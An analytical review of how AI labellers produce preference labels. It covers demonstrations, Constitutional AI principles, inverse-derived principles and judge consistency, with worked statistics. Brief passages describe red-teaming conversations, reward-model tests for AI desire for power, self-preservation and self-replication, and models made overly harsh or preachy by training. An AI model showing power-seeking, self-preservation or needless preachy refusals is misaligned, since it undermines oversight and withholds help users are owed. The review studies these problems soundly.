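Lee and colleagues suggest that the labeller may already have understood summarisation and helpful dialogue well enough, so examples were unhelpful or distracting. This implies that it understood harmlessness less well. The suggestion is consistent with the findings on random labels, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that detailed criteria helped only on summaries because harmlessness is easier to grasp. Both explanations can be true if harmlessness is a simple idea on which the labeller and the raters differed.

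There is some reason to think that the crowdworkers and the model judged harmlessness differently. The crowdworkers who labelled the harmlessness data tended to reward evasive replies, while an instruction-tuned model might well rate a careful, informative reply as equally safe. In one of the two printed demonstrations, the less harmful response is evasive, which gives the labeller some indication of what the crowdworkers preferred.

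Another possible explanation is the wording of the harmlessness prompt, though this is only an inference from the printed prompt and Lee and colleagues do not propose it. The preamble tells the labeller to choose the most harmful response, but the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", which in ordinary English would mean the safer one. A labeller that followed the ending would pick the safer response, and the scoring would count this as a vote for the more harmful one. The demonstrations remove the contradiction because both mark the more harmful response as "preferred". The summary and helpfulness prompts have no such conflict because they tell the labeller to choose the better response.

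The odd wording may come from the original human task. Bai and colleagues say they asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful response at each step of the conversation, and suspect this helped make the models trained on those choices evasive. If the wording did come from that task, the preamble matches the question the raters were asked, and only the ending is out of place.

A small amount of misreading would be enough to produce the whole gain. Suppose that the labeller agrees with people on 72.1% of pairs when it reads the prompt correctly, as it did with two demonstrations, and on the remaining 27.9% when it reads the prompt backwards. To score 69.4%, the zero-shot result, it has to read the prompt backwards on about 6% of pairs:

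$$0.94 \times 72.1 + 0.06 \times 27.9 \approx 69.4$$

The misreading can be partial. A weak bias towards the safer response would change the verdict only on pairs where the labeller would otherwise rate the two responses almost equally.

With the base preamble, the first demonstration produced 2.3 of the 2.7 points of improvement. This supports the wording explanation, because one example is enough to establish the meaning of a word but seems too little to convey an unfamiliar standard of harm. The results with reasoning are evidence against it. A rationale that names the more harmful response should clear up the confusion as well as a demonstration does, so reasoning should have helped the zero-shot prompts more on harmlessness than on the other tasks, but it did not. The wording explanation also assumes that the zero-shot prompt had the same ending as the two-shot prompt, which is the only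 version Lee and colleagues print.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could test the original prompt and a second version that ends with "More harmful response=" on the same pairs, each with zero, one and two demonstrations. If the wording caused the problem, the new ending should raise the zero-shot score to about 72%, and demonstrations should then add almost nothing. If the labeller instead poorly understood what the raters counted as harmful, the new ending should change little, and demonstrations should still add two points or more. The result could also fall in between, since both explanations could be true.

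It would help to include a version that keeps the original ending and adds one sentence saying that "preferred" here means more harmful, which removes the contradiction without revealing anything about the raters' taste. The experiment would need more than the 3,000 to 4,000 pairs that Lee and colleagues used, because it compares two differences. Anthropic's harmlessness set has over 40,000 training pairs. If about a tenth of verdicts change between prompts, using all these pairs would reduce the margin of error on the comparison to around half a percentage point.

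### What ten random demonstrations rule out

Lee and colleagues tested whether demonstrations had failed on summaries only because they had picked bad ones. They ran the base one-shot prompt ten more times, each with a different, randomly selected demonstration. The best run reached 76.1%, the same score as the base prompt with no demonstration.

This makes bad luck in the original choice an unlikely explanation. If half of all possible demonstrations raised the score on these pairs, ten random draws would include none of them about 0.1% of the time. If a quarter did, that would happen about 6% of the time. So demonstrations that help on this task are probably a minority. The typical one may even do slight harm, because if demonstrations had no effect, the highest of ten noisy scores would usually beat the baseline.

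The trials don't show whether some rare demonstration works well, or whether a developer could find it. They used the same demonstration for every pair in a run. A developer could look up a demonstration that resembles each new pair, such as one about a family quarrel for a post about a family quarrel. Results from randomly selected demonstrations are little evidence of how well that would work. The trials also don't cover helpfulness, the detailed preamble or prompts with several demonstrations.

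Random selection also has a weakness, because each example shows a single rater's verdict, and perhaps one such verdict in six goes against the majority. Hand-picking can avoid these examples, but the hand-picked demonstration scored 76.0%, so avoiding them did not help much here.

### Examples that clarify whose behaviour to judge

An earlier test, also about harm, favoured demonstrations more clearly. Bai and colleagues collected 254 red-teaming conversations, in which crowdworkers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. They used only conversations that both the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or the highest possible harmfulness score, and they balanced the two groups. A language model then classified the assistant's behaviour as harmful or ethical. Bai and colleagues report that demonstrations and chain-of-thought each improved significantly on the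 zero-shot result.

With only 254 conversations and an accuracy of, say, 85%, the test's margin of error is about 4 points either way, so only a gain of several points would be convincing. The task also differs from preference labelling. The model judged one conversation at a time instead of comparing two responses, and the selection removed all the doubtful cases, where a labeller most needs to know the raters' criterion.

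Yet the question was easy to misinterpret. The person in these conversations usually behaved badly, and deliberately so, while the model had to judge only the assistant. Bai and colleagues say this may have made the task harder for small models and for zero-shot prompts. An example in which the person asks for something terrible, the assistant declines and the label is "ethical" makes the question clear. Longer prompts with examples probably improved the toxicity ratings in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment for the same reason. In all three cases where demonstrations appear to have helped, the task could be misinterpreted.

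Bai and colleagues also included examples in the prompt that produced their harmlessness labels. Each example had its own conversation, pair of responses and randomly drawn principle. Their usual labeller was a pretrained model without instruction tuning, much like the models Min and colleagues studied, so seeing the format could help it more than it could help PaLM 2.

### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

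Two studies of AI judges found that adding examples to the prompt makes their verdicts more consistent. Consistency is easier to measure than agreement with people because it requires no human labels, but a judge can be consistent and still wrong if it makes the same mistake every time.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested GPT-4 on pairs of very similar answers. For each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench, they sampled two answers from GPT-3.5 and showed them to GPT-4 in both orders. GPT-4 could choose either answer or declare a tie. With no examples in the prompt, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30.0%. With three examples, one for each possible verdict, consistency rose to 77.5%.

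That is a rise from 52 pairs to 62. The net gain of ten is less convincing if many other pairs became inconsistent, and the two percentages do not show how many did. The tie example may also have raised consistency merely by making GPT-4 readier to declare ties, without making it any better at telling good answers from bad ones. Both answers came from the same model, so a tie was often a reasonable verdict, and a judge that called every pair a tie would be 100% consistent.

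Zheng and colleagues measured agreement separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen human give the same verdict on a random question. On first-turn questions with the default zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time when ties counted and 85% without them. Humans agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties and 81% without. The 66% agreement is close to the 65.0% consistency, but the two figures measure different things on different pairs of answers.

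Zheng and colleagues warn that high consistency may not mean high accuracy and that the examples might introduce new biases. GPT-4 wrote the judgements in the examples, so the examples contained no independent human standard. The longer prompts also made each call four times as expensive, and they kept the zero-shot prompt as their default.

In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to 128 demonstrations in their main experiments. The model rated answers to primary-school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without demonstrations, nearly half of its ratings changed when it rated the same answers twice. In the many-shot tests, which used 200 problems, its ratings from two runs matched more often as the number of demonstrations grew.

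The ratings and reasons in these demonstrations were GPT-4o's own earlier zero-shot verdicts. They could make its use of the scale more consistent by showing it the scores it usually gives to different kinds of answer, but they could not add information about human judgement. Adding problems and answers without ratings had almost no effect on consistency, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that inputs are useful only when paired with labels.

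Song and colleagues argue that a judge's ratings need not be perfectly accurate as long as they are consistent, but a judge that gives every answer a 7 is consistent and useless. To test quality, they had GPT-4o compare its many-shot evaluations with its zero-shot ones, swapping the order to reduce position bias. The many-shot evaluations won more often. However, GPT-4o was judging its own work, and they did not compare the evaluations with human labels or with the correct answers to the maths problems. The study supports using many examples to stabilise a rating scale, but it gives almost no evidence that they bring ratings closer to human ones.

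### How many examples, and whose taste?

The best number of demonstrations depends on what the developer wants from them. In Min and colleagues' experiments, four demonstrations gave a clear benefit, and scores rose little beyond eight. Song and colleagues found that consistency stopped improving at 256 and 512 demonstrations, although GPT-4o's ratings of its own evaluations kept rising. PaLM 2's labels matched people's less often with eight demonstrations than with none. The models, tasks and measures all differ, so these results are compatible. For agreement with human preferences, the safest course is to start with no demonstrations and add one or two only if they help on held-out pairs.

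Song and colleagues note that judges are also sensitive to which examples the prompt contains and to their order. They drew fresh random examples for each test problem so that the results would not depend on one lucky set. A developer who uses one fixed set for every pair risks choosing a poor one, and can reduce that risk by trying several sets and orders before labelling the full data.

None of these experiments asked a labeller to match the preferences of one person or a small group. Examples should help more there. A few of an editor's past choices might show that she dislikes jokes in summaries, which general instructions cannot reveal, and examples from one person avoid the disagreement between raters that adds noise to pooled data. But Min and colleagues suspect that examples may fail when the model has not already learned the link between inputs and labels, which could be the case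 for an unusual taste.

A developer can check whether the labeller has learned a person's taste from the examples by shuffling the labels among them and running the prompt again. If agreement with the person stays the same, the labeller has not learned her taste, and written criteria may work better. The check needs a fair number of her verdicts. With 300 test pairs, if a fifth of the labeller's choices change between the two prompts, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the check would detect only a large effect.

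## What do written principles change?

A written principle changes the question the labeller answers. This can alter many labels without bringing them closer to the ones people would give, and most experiments with longer or more specific instructions have found only small gains in agreement with people. Principles are more useful when a developer wants something that neither the labeller nor the existing human labels already favour, which is why Anthropic developed Constitutional AI.

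### How Constitutional AI labels a pair

Bai and colleagues included one of 16 principles, chosen at random, in each labelling prompt. Several demonstrations came before it, each with its own randomly chosen principle. The labeller compared two responses that the model in training had given to a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers rescaled the labeller's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" to add up to 1 and used them as the label.

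A demonstration has the same principle as the pair to label only about one time in 16. Because the labeller is shown questions that vary, it is probably less likely to copy a single criterion from the demonstrations.

Each pair gets one label under one principle, so about 11,400 of the harmlessness labels come from each principle. Most of the 16 are slightly different wordings of an instruction to choose the less harmful or more ethical response. Two cover only manner, such as which response is more "thoughtful, respectful and cordial". Another is to choose the response that sounds more like someone such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Three include a warning against a harsh or preachy tone. Bai and colleagues call their selection ad hoc and think a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop such principles.

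### Two principles that disagree about a pair

One principle begins "Choose the response that is less harmful" and focuses on whether either response encourages illegal, unethical or immoral activity. Another also favours the less harmful response, but includes the instruction to "try to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive."

Suppose a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's wifi without permission. Response A refuses, calls the request a serious crime and urges the user to think about what kind of person they want to be. Response B refuses in one sentence and suggests asking the neighbour for the password, but also mentions that many people never change the default one. A is slightly safer but much preachier. The labeller might put the probability that A is better at 0.75 under the principle that mentions only harm, and at 0.30 under the one that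 also warns against preachiness.

The label for this pair depends on the draw, but the reward model learns from many similar pairs with different draws. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, and q is the probability that the label gives to A, the training loss is

$$L(q)=-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is linear in q, so the average loss over random draws equals the loss for the average label. If the three principles about tone each give A 0.30 and the other 13 each give it 0.75, the average label is

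$$\frac{13\times 0.75+3\times 0.30}{16}\approx 0.67$$

The loss is then lowest when the reward model scores A above B by about 0.69. Without the three principles about tone, the gap would be 1.10. The mixture therefore weakens the reward for preaching but does not reverse it. On these numbers, reversing it would take nine principles about tone out of 16.

### What Bai and colleagues saw when they mixed and reworded principles

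Bai and colleagues report that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model notably more robust than using the same principle for every label. This is probably because each wording has its own quirks, which partly cancel when the wordings are mixed. For example, labels made only with the King and Gandhi principle might reward lofty language, and a policy trained on them would learn to produce it. Mixing cannot remove a bias that affects the labels under every wording, such as the labeller's mistaken idea of harm.

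"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that models trained for too long became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory responses, and thought this improved the models' behaviour.

Both observations are qualitative. Bai and colleagues give no scores for one principle against 16, or for the old wording against the new. They also did not measure how principles affect agreement with human labels, since they used their 438 test comparisons to compare models and reasoning. In the earlier, rewriting stage of Constitutional AI, they found that using more principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness scores of the rewritten responses. They expected more principles to make the responses more varied, but did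 not measure this.

### Many specific principles or one general idea?

A list of principles can only cover the faults its writers thought of. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a few sentences about what is good for humanity could replace such a list. They used the same labelling procedure, with a pretrained 175-billion-parameter model as the labeller, and trained reward models on its labels.

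The specific principles targeted five traits in an AI system's recommendations or statements about itself: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, risk-seeking, and insistence on having its own identity. Each trait had four principles, such as "Which of these responses indicates less of a desire for power and control?", and nearly 20,000 model-written questions designed to elicit it. The general set had nine principles, including the question of which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

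Kundu and colleagues trained a "trait" reward model on the specific principles and two reward models on the general ones. One of the general models used the same questions and responses as the trait model, so any difference between the two comes from the principles. The other used 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

Nine sets of about 1,000 questions each tested the reward models on traits close to the original five. A typical question asks whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals, and the reward model should score "No" above "Yes". Two further sets covered ordinary harm and helpfulness. One has 500 pairs of responses for which four crowdworkers all agreed on the less harmful response, and the other has the 438 comparisons from Bai and colleagues.

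On the nine trait tests, the trait model was slightly more accurate on average than the general models, though they nearly matched it on some traits. Kundu and colleagues plot most of the accuracies without stating them, but they do report that the general models preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time on the self-identity test. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so this is only a little better than guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the link between an AI system's sense of identity and the good of humanity is tenuous, which would give the labeller little basis for choosing an answer.

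The ranking reversed on the other two sets, where both general models beat the trait model. The one trained on the wider range of questions even detected harmful responses better than a reward model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Specific principles therefore gave better control over the faults they named, while general ones carried over better to faults that nobody had listed. (General principles also conflicted with helpfulness, so Kundu and colleagues added human helpfulness labels for one of their trained assistants.)

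These accuracies are for reward models, so they depend on both the quality of the labels and how well the model learned from them. On the trait tests, the general principles worked well only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters, with a jump in accuracy between 52 billion and 175 billion. The labeller was the same throughout, so the jump does not show how large a labeller must be to apply a general principle.

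Reward models did better when trained on response pairs from a 6.4-billion-parameter model than on pairs from a 175-billion-parameter one. Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the larger model's two responses often differed only in phrasing. If two responses treat power alike, a labeller can't use a principle about power to choose between them and may choose on style instead.

Specific principles can also contradict each other. One of the four principles on self-identity favours the response with "greater belief in the continuity of identity", while another favours the response that avoids implying a persistent identity. If one response affirms a lasting identity and the other denies it, these two principles tend to produce opposite labels, so mixing them mostly adds noise.

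### When a criterion adds information

With two responses to choose from, every verdict that changes either starts to match the human label or stops matching it. If new criteria change a share c of the verdicts, and a share s of the changed verdicts match the rater, agreement changes by

$$\Delta = c\,(2s-1)$$

Criteria can therefore fail in two ways. They may describe what the labeller already does, so c is close to zero, or they may change many verdicts but move them away from the raters' verdicts about as often as toward them, so s is close to one half. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, for example, detailed criteria raised PaLM 2's zero-shot agreement on summaries by 1.3 points. If the criteria changed a tenth of the verdicts, only about 57% of those changes were improvements.

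This may explain why detailed criteria helped a little on summaries but not on dialogue. A labeller could not easily infer some of the criteria OpenAI gave its raters, such as how much of a post a summary has to cover. In dialogue, it probably already interpreted "helpful" much as the raters did. When judging harmlessness, it probably did not share the raters' preference for evasive replies, and a definition of harm that does not mention evasiveness would not change that.

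If this is right, developers should write criteria for the points on which the labeller's own preferences are wrong. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives some idea of these preferences by listing the response attributes associated with LLM judges' choices. Assertiveness, creativity and depth have some of the strongest positive associations, with accuracies of about 65%, where chance is 50%. Moralising has a weaker positive association, at 57.8%. A warning against preachiness could therefore correct an existing preference, while a request for depth would mostly ask for something the labeller already favours.

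### Do longer instructions help?

Several studies have varied how much guidance an AI judge's prompt contains. Most asked the judge to rate responses or mark them right or wrong instead of choosing between two, so they provide only indirect evidence of how written principles affect preference labels.

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, found that highly detailed instructions helped LLM judges only a little. They also tried a method without any instructions, which used a model's perplexity as the measure of quality. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens it is

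$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})\Big)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. This sometimes matched human judgements better than prompting did, especially on the quality of the writing. If a model's token probabilities already track what people regard as good writing, a definition of good writing has little left to add. However, Murugadoss and colleagues measured the match by correlation, which ignores some changes that instructions can make. If better instructions lowered every rating by a point, for example, the correlation would stay the same.

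More detailed instructions can also lower a labeller's agreement with people. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compared four prompts of different length and specificity for judging whether answers were correct. GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agreed well with people even without specific instructions, and improved slightly with more detail. The other judges agreed with people less as the instructions grew, possibly because weaker models could not follow so many at once. The labeller's default cannot explain this decline. Even a correct and informative criterion can lower agreement if the labeller applies it badly, which may partly explain why the rubric prompt did so poorly with the two 8-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues tested.

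Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten reasoning models that are much stronger, and longer prompts improved their ratings of toxicity but not of sentiment. People also agreed less about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), which fits the idea that guidance is useful where the meaning of a rating is less obvious. There was little room for improvement, though, because the models' average toxicity ratings with the shortest prompt were already within 0.21 points of the human average on a seven-point scale. The longest prompt, which also added examples, reduced the gap to 0.12.

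### The wording of a principle

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 185 individual principles on human preference data. The principles came from sources including Anthropic's constitution, a public consultation and psychological theories of values. Llama 3 8B applied each principle to 1,800 pairs of responses, about 600 each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general conversation. Every prompt included three demonstrations, and the responses appeared in random order.

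Average agreement with the human choices was only 57.8%. On helpfulness the average was 58.6%, and the best principle, at 68.5%, was one of the plainest, "Choose the response that provides the better answer". It leaves the criterion almost entirely to the labeller, so one would expect it to do as well as more specific principles if the labeller and the raters already had a similar idea of helpfulness.

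On harmlessness, the highest-scoring principles were more specific, including ones about human rights and personal safety. They scored 61.6%, which was 5.2 points above the average of 56.4%. This is weak evidence that they are better, because if all 185 principles were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still be expected to lead the average by about 5.5 points through luck. Errors on the same pairs are partly shared, which makes the expected lead smaller. The 9.9-point lead on helpfulness is too large for luck to explain.

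The worst principles scored close to chance. Those against giving financial advice and in favour of caution about medical advice both scored 51.3% across all the data. Most conversations involve neither money nor medicine, so these principles usually gave the labeller an irrelevant criterion in place of a useful one. Drawing principles at random for each pair carries the same risk if the list includes narrow ones. Kundu and colleagues avoided this by using each set of specific principles only on questions about the matching trait.

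Kyrychenko and colleagues also compared principles describing what a response should do with principles describing what it should avoid. The positive ones had 27% higher odds of matching the human choice. Starting from 55% agreement, that means about 61%, so their description of the positive principles as 27% more likely to match overstates the difference. Principles about a trait, such as being reliable, had 5% lower odds than principles about an action, a difference of only about one percentage point.

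The comparison does not show that rewording a principle would improve it. Two of the researchers sorted the existing principles into positive and negative ones, so the groups differ in subject as well as wording. Many of the negative principles cover narrow topics that are irrelevant to most pairs, which could explain some or all of the gap. A better test would be to write each principle both ways and apply both versions to the same pairs. The results also come from one small labeller, and a larger one might be less sensitive to wording. Agreement with people also did not predict which principles a trained model would follow, since models that Kyrychenko and colleagues trained on Anthropic's principles did better on the negative, specific ones.

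### Who decides what a vague principle means?

Kundu and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own general principles. A principle that asks for whatever is best for humanity leaves the AI system to interpret that phrase. Its interpretation will depend on its training data in ways that nobody fully understands, and will probably vary with culture, language and period. The developer therefore gives most of the choice of value to the labeller, despite appearing to have made it.

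*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that courts must balance competing interests when existing rules and precedents do not settle a case. The judge's values matter more the further a case is from earlier ones. A labeller that has only a sentence about the good of humanity is like a judge with no rule or precedent that settles the case, and this is true for almost every pair it compares.

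*C3AI* gives the objection some support. The principles with the highest agreement across all the data concerned close caregiving, holistic care and putting loved ones first, topics that have little to do with most chatbot requests. The labeller may have treated these principles as a general request for a good response and applied its own standard.

One reply is that human raters also interpret vague instructions in their own way. Bai and colleagues argue that developers cannot avoid choosing some principles for an AI system, and that principles they don't write down stay hidden. This is a fair reason not to treat human labels as neutral, but it does not show that the AI labeller's interpretation is a good one. Thousands of raters also interpret instructions differently, and some of their differences cancel out, whereas a single AI labeller applies the same default interpretation to every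 pair of responses.

*Living constitutions* (2026) notes that people can read, cite and argue with a written constitution. This is an advantage over a large set of labels, but a smaller one when the principles are vague. Most people will agree that an AI system should do what is best for humanity, but they won't learn from that principle how the labeller chooses between two answers about immigration or assisted dying. To debate those choices, people would need to see a sample of the labels alongside the principles.

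More specific principles would reduce the labeller's discretion, and Kundu and colleagues conclude that both general and specific principles are useful. But nobody can write a rule for every case, and a long list brings back the problem of irrelevant and contradictory principles. Caputo proposes that developers combine rules with decided cases, as courts do. The labelling prompts in both Anthropic papers already do this in a small way, because their demonstrations show a principle next to a verdict. For the wifi request, a demonstration in which the preachy refusal loses would show the labeller what "too preachy" means better than another adjective would.

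A developer can also measure how much a vague principle leaves to interpretation. Two labellers from different companies could label the same 400 pairs, first using the principle and then when asked only which response is better. If the principle hardly changes either labeller's verdicts, it adds little to their default judgments. If it changes many verdicts but the labellers still disagree on, say, a fifth of the pairs (with a margin of error of about 4 points), the developer can read those 80 pairs and write more specific principles or demonstrations for the cases that matter.

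## Can examples be turned into principles, and does that work better?

A developer with 65 human-labelled pairs can put them in the prompt as demonstrations, or have a model summarise them as a few principles and include only those. Derived principles can make a labeller follow labels that it would otherwise mostly contradict. It is not yet clear whether they work better than the pairs themselves. In the most direct comparison so far, the largest model did better with examples, but the test was not well controlled.

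### How Inverse Constitutional AI derives principles

Constitutional AI starts with principles and produces labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this. They start with labels p_o and look for a list c of at most n principles that lets a model M reproduce them:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |c|\le n$$

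Nobody can search every possible list, so their method approximates the best one in five steps.

1. A language model sees one pair with its label and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. A second prompt asks for rules that select bad responses, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds.
2. An embedding model turns each rule into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
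3. The method keeps one random rule from each group and drops the others as duplicates.
4. A model applies every remaining rule to every pair and answers "A", "B" or "not applicable". Comparing these answers with the human labels gives each rule a count of correct and incorrect votes.
5. The method discards rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

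A labeller then receives the finished list and a pair without its label, and the score is its agreement with the human choice.

The testing in steps 4 and 5 matters most. On one dataset, choosing rules at random instead of testing them lowered agreement from 66.4% to 40.8%. Keeping duplicate rules raised agreement from 66.4% to 70.0%, possibly because repetition helps when the rules go against what the model would normally choose.

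### Labels that match the model's defaults, and labels that oppose them

Findeis and colleagues compared derived principles with a default prompt that asks for the better response. Three small synthetic datasets follow known rules, such as preferring cats over dogs or truthful answers over false ones. AlpacaEval has 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. The "reversed" rows swap every label, so the right answer is the response that people rejected. The figures are percentage agreement, averaged over six runs.

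| Labels | Labeller | Default prompt | Derived principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats over dogs, and similar | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| Truthful, helpful, polite, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6 | 68.5 |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9 | 39.5 |
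| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9 | 66.4 |

The synthetic scores are optimistic because the researchers tested the principles on the same 30 pairs they derived them from. For AlpacaEval, they derived principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others.

On the original AlpacaEval labels, principles made little difference. GPT-4o scored 4 points lower with them, but a test of 65 pairs has a margin of error of about 11 points. Averaging the runs would not shrink that margin much, because they probably shared most of their test pairs, as the default scores varied by only about 3 points between runs. If the loss is real, the prompt may be partly the cause, because a labeller that follows it chooses at random when no principle applies, instead of using its own judgement.

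GPT-4o's gain of nearly 40 points on the reversed labels is far too large to be noise. But those labels can be summed up as "choose the worse response", and swapping the default labeller's verdicts gives 72.3%, more than the principles achieved. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona" that chooses against the model's usual preferences even where no principle applies. The result is therefore good evidence that principles can override a labeller's defaults, but weaker evidence that they capture the details of anyone's preferences.

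Following such principles also requires a capable model. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed below 50% with lists that GPT-4o wrote. Claude 3 Opus reached about 59% and Claude 3 Haiku about 60% with a list on which GPT-4o reached 70%.

In another test, GPT-4o mini derived one set of principles from 100 pairs of Anthropic's helpfulness data and another from 100 pairs of its harmlessness data, then labelled 1,000 new pairs of each kind. It did better with the principles than with the default prompt on both.

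For one demographic group in PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, principles raised agreement from 58.3% to 77.2%. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers tested the principles on the same 30 pairs they had derived them from, and had selected only pairs in which the group preferred a response from the model Mistral 7B. A rule that favours Mistral's style would score well on these pairs even if people chose the responses for other reasons.

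The baselines include a small reward model fine-tuned on the same training pairs, which reached only 38.5% on the reversed AlpacaEval labels. No baseline puts the training pairs in the labeller's prompt, so these experiments can't show whether the summary was better than the examples.

### A worked example with six short answers

Suppose that a rater has labelled six pairs and chosen the shorter answer every time.

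| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did the Berlin Wall fall? | 6 words | 74 words |
| How many grams are in an ounce? | 9 words | 58 words |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 5 words | 66 words |
| Is a tomato a fruit? | 14 words | 90 words |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 4 words | 81 words |
| What does "ibid." mean? | 12 words | 70 words |

Each rejected answer gives the fact and then adds background that nobody requested. A model might propose two rules, "Select the response that is shorter" and "Select the response that leaves out unrequested background". Both are right on all six pairs, so they tie with a score of 6. Suppose the method keeps the first.

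The seventh request is for help resetting a tripped circuit breaker. Response A is a nine-word instruction to open the panel and flip the switch. Response B explains in 60 words that the switch must go fully off before it goes on, and that a breaker that trips again needs an electrician. A labeller that follows the principle picks A. A labeller that has the six pairs in its prompt might pick B, because the rejected answers all contained padding and B has none. It might also copy the pattern of length in the pairs and pick A. The developer can't easily predict which it will pick.

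If the rater prefers B, the developer can add the pair to the data and run the ranking again. The first rule then has six correct votes and one incorrect vote, for a score of 5. The second rule doesn't apply to the new pair, since neither response contains unrequested background, so it keeps its score of 6 and moves ahead. A careful reader could have caught the problem earlier by noticing that "shorter" is a bad rule for instructions.

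### Several lists can fit the same labels

Real datasets have the same ambiguity. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which Findeis co-authored, applied the method with six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, to AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. On PRISM, principles that DeepSeek v3.1 derived and then applied reproduced 65.7% of new labels, and GPT-4o mini's reproduced 66.0%. Yet DeepSeek's list includes rules about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o mini's includes rules favouring cash-flow advice and detailed cleaning steps. Because the two lists did about equally well, either could be taken as a description of what the raters wanted.

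Some principles fit the training labels mostly by luck. In one run on AlpacaEval, DeepSeek's principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs they applied to, but only 59% on new ones. The median principle applied to 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs. With so few pairs, a principle unrelated to the rater's taste has a good chance of getting them all right. The original method's 10% threshold only partly guards against this, because 10% of 65 pairs is about seven.

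A list of principles also lacks a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Clifford and colleagues compared a labeller that reads the whole list with a majority vote over the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, and the labeller was more accurate (64.5% against 60.7%). Some of its accuracy therefore probably comes from its own judgement rather than the principles.

The meaning of a principle also depends on the model. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for one model run twice. This makes it risky to derive principles with one model and label with another without checking the results.

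Better rules reduce some of these problems. Clifford and colleagues dropped weak candidates early and had the model rewrite middling ones after seeing where they failed, often by adding an exception. The labeller's accuracy rose by only a point, to 65.5%, but majority voting reached 64.6%, so the rewritten rules seem to determine more of the decision on their own. Others have changed the first step. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) asks the model for more general rules, and *Democratic ICAI* collects competing explanations from a debate between personas.

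### The closest comparison with the original examples

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual users' choices from their earlier ones, often only 5 to 15 pairs. A model first guesses why the user made each choice. It then either summarises these guesses in a short description of the user, called a persona, or supplies selected pairs as demonstrations. The next table gives percentage agreement with the users' other choices.

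| Labeller | Data | Default | Persona | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chatbot Arena | 54.2 | 50.9 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chatbot Arena | 53.7 | 57.4 | 55.1 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chatbot Arena | 56.7 | 53.7 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PRISM | 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PRISM | 52.8 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PRISM | 54.4 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 57.0 |

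The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only pairs on which AI judges disagreed. Each score's margin of error is about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.2 on PRISM.

With the 70B model, examples beat personas by 8.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.9 on PRISM, and both gaps exceed the noise. Adding the persona to the examples did not improve the score further. With the two smaller models, the differences are mostly within the margin of error and depend on how well the model writes the persona. When the 8B model used persona-writing instructions that the 70B model had helped to optimise, its persona score rose to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena, ahead of examples alone, and matched examples alone on PRISM at about 55%.

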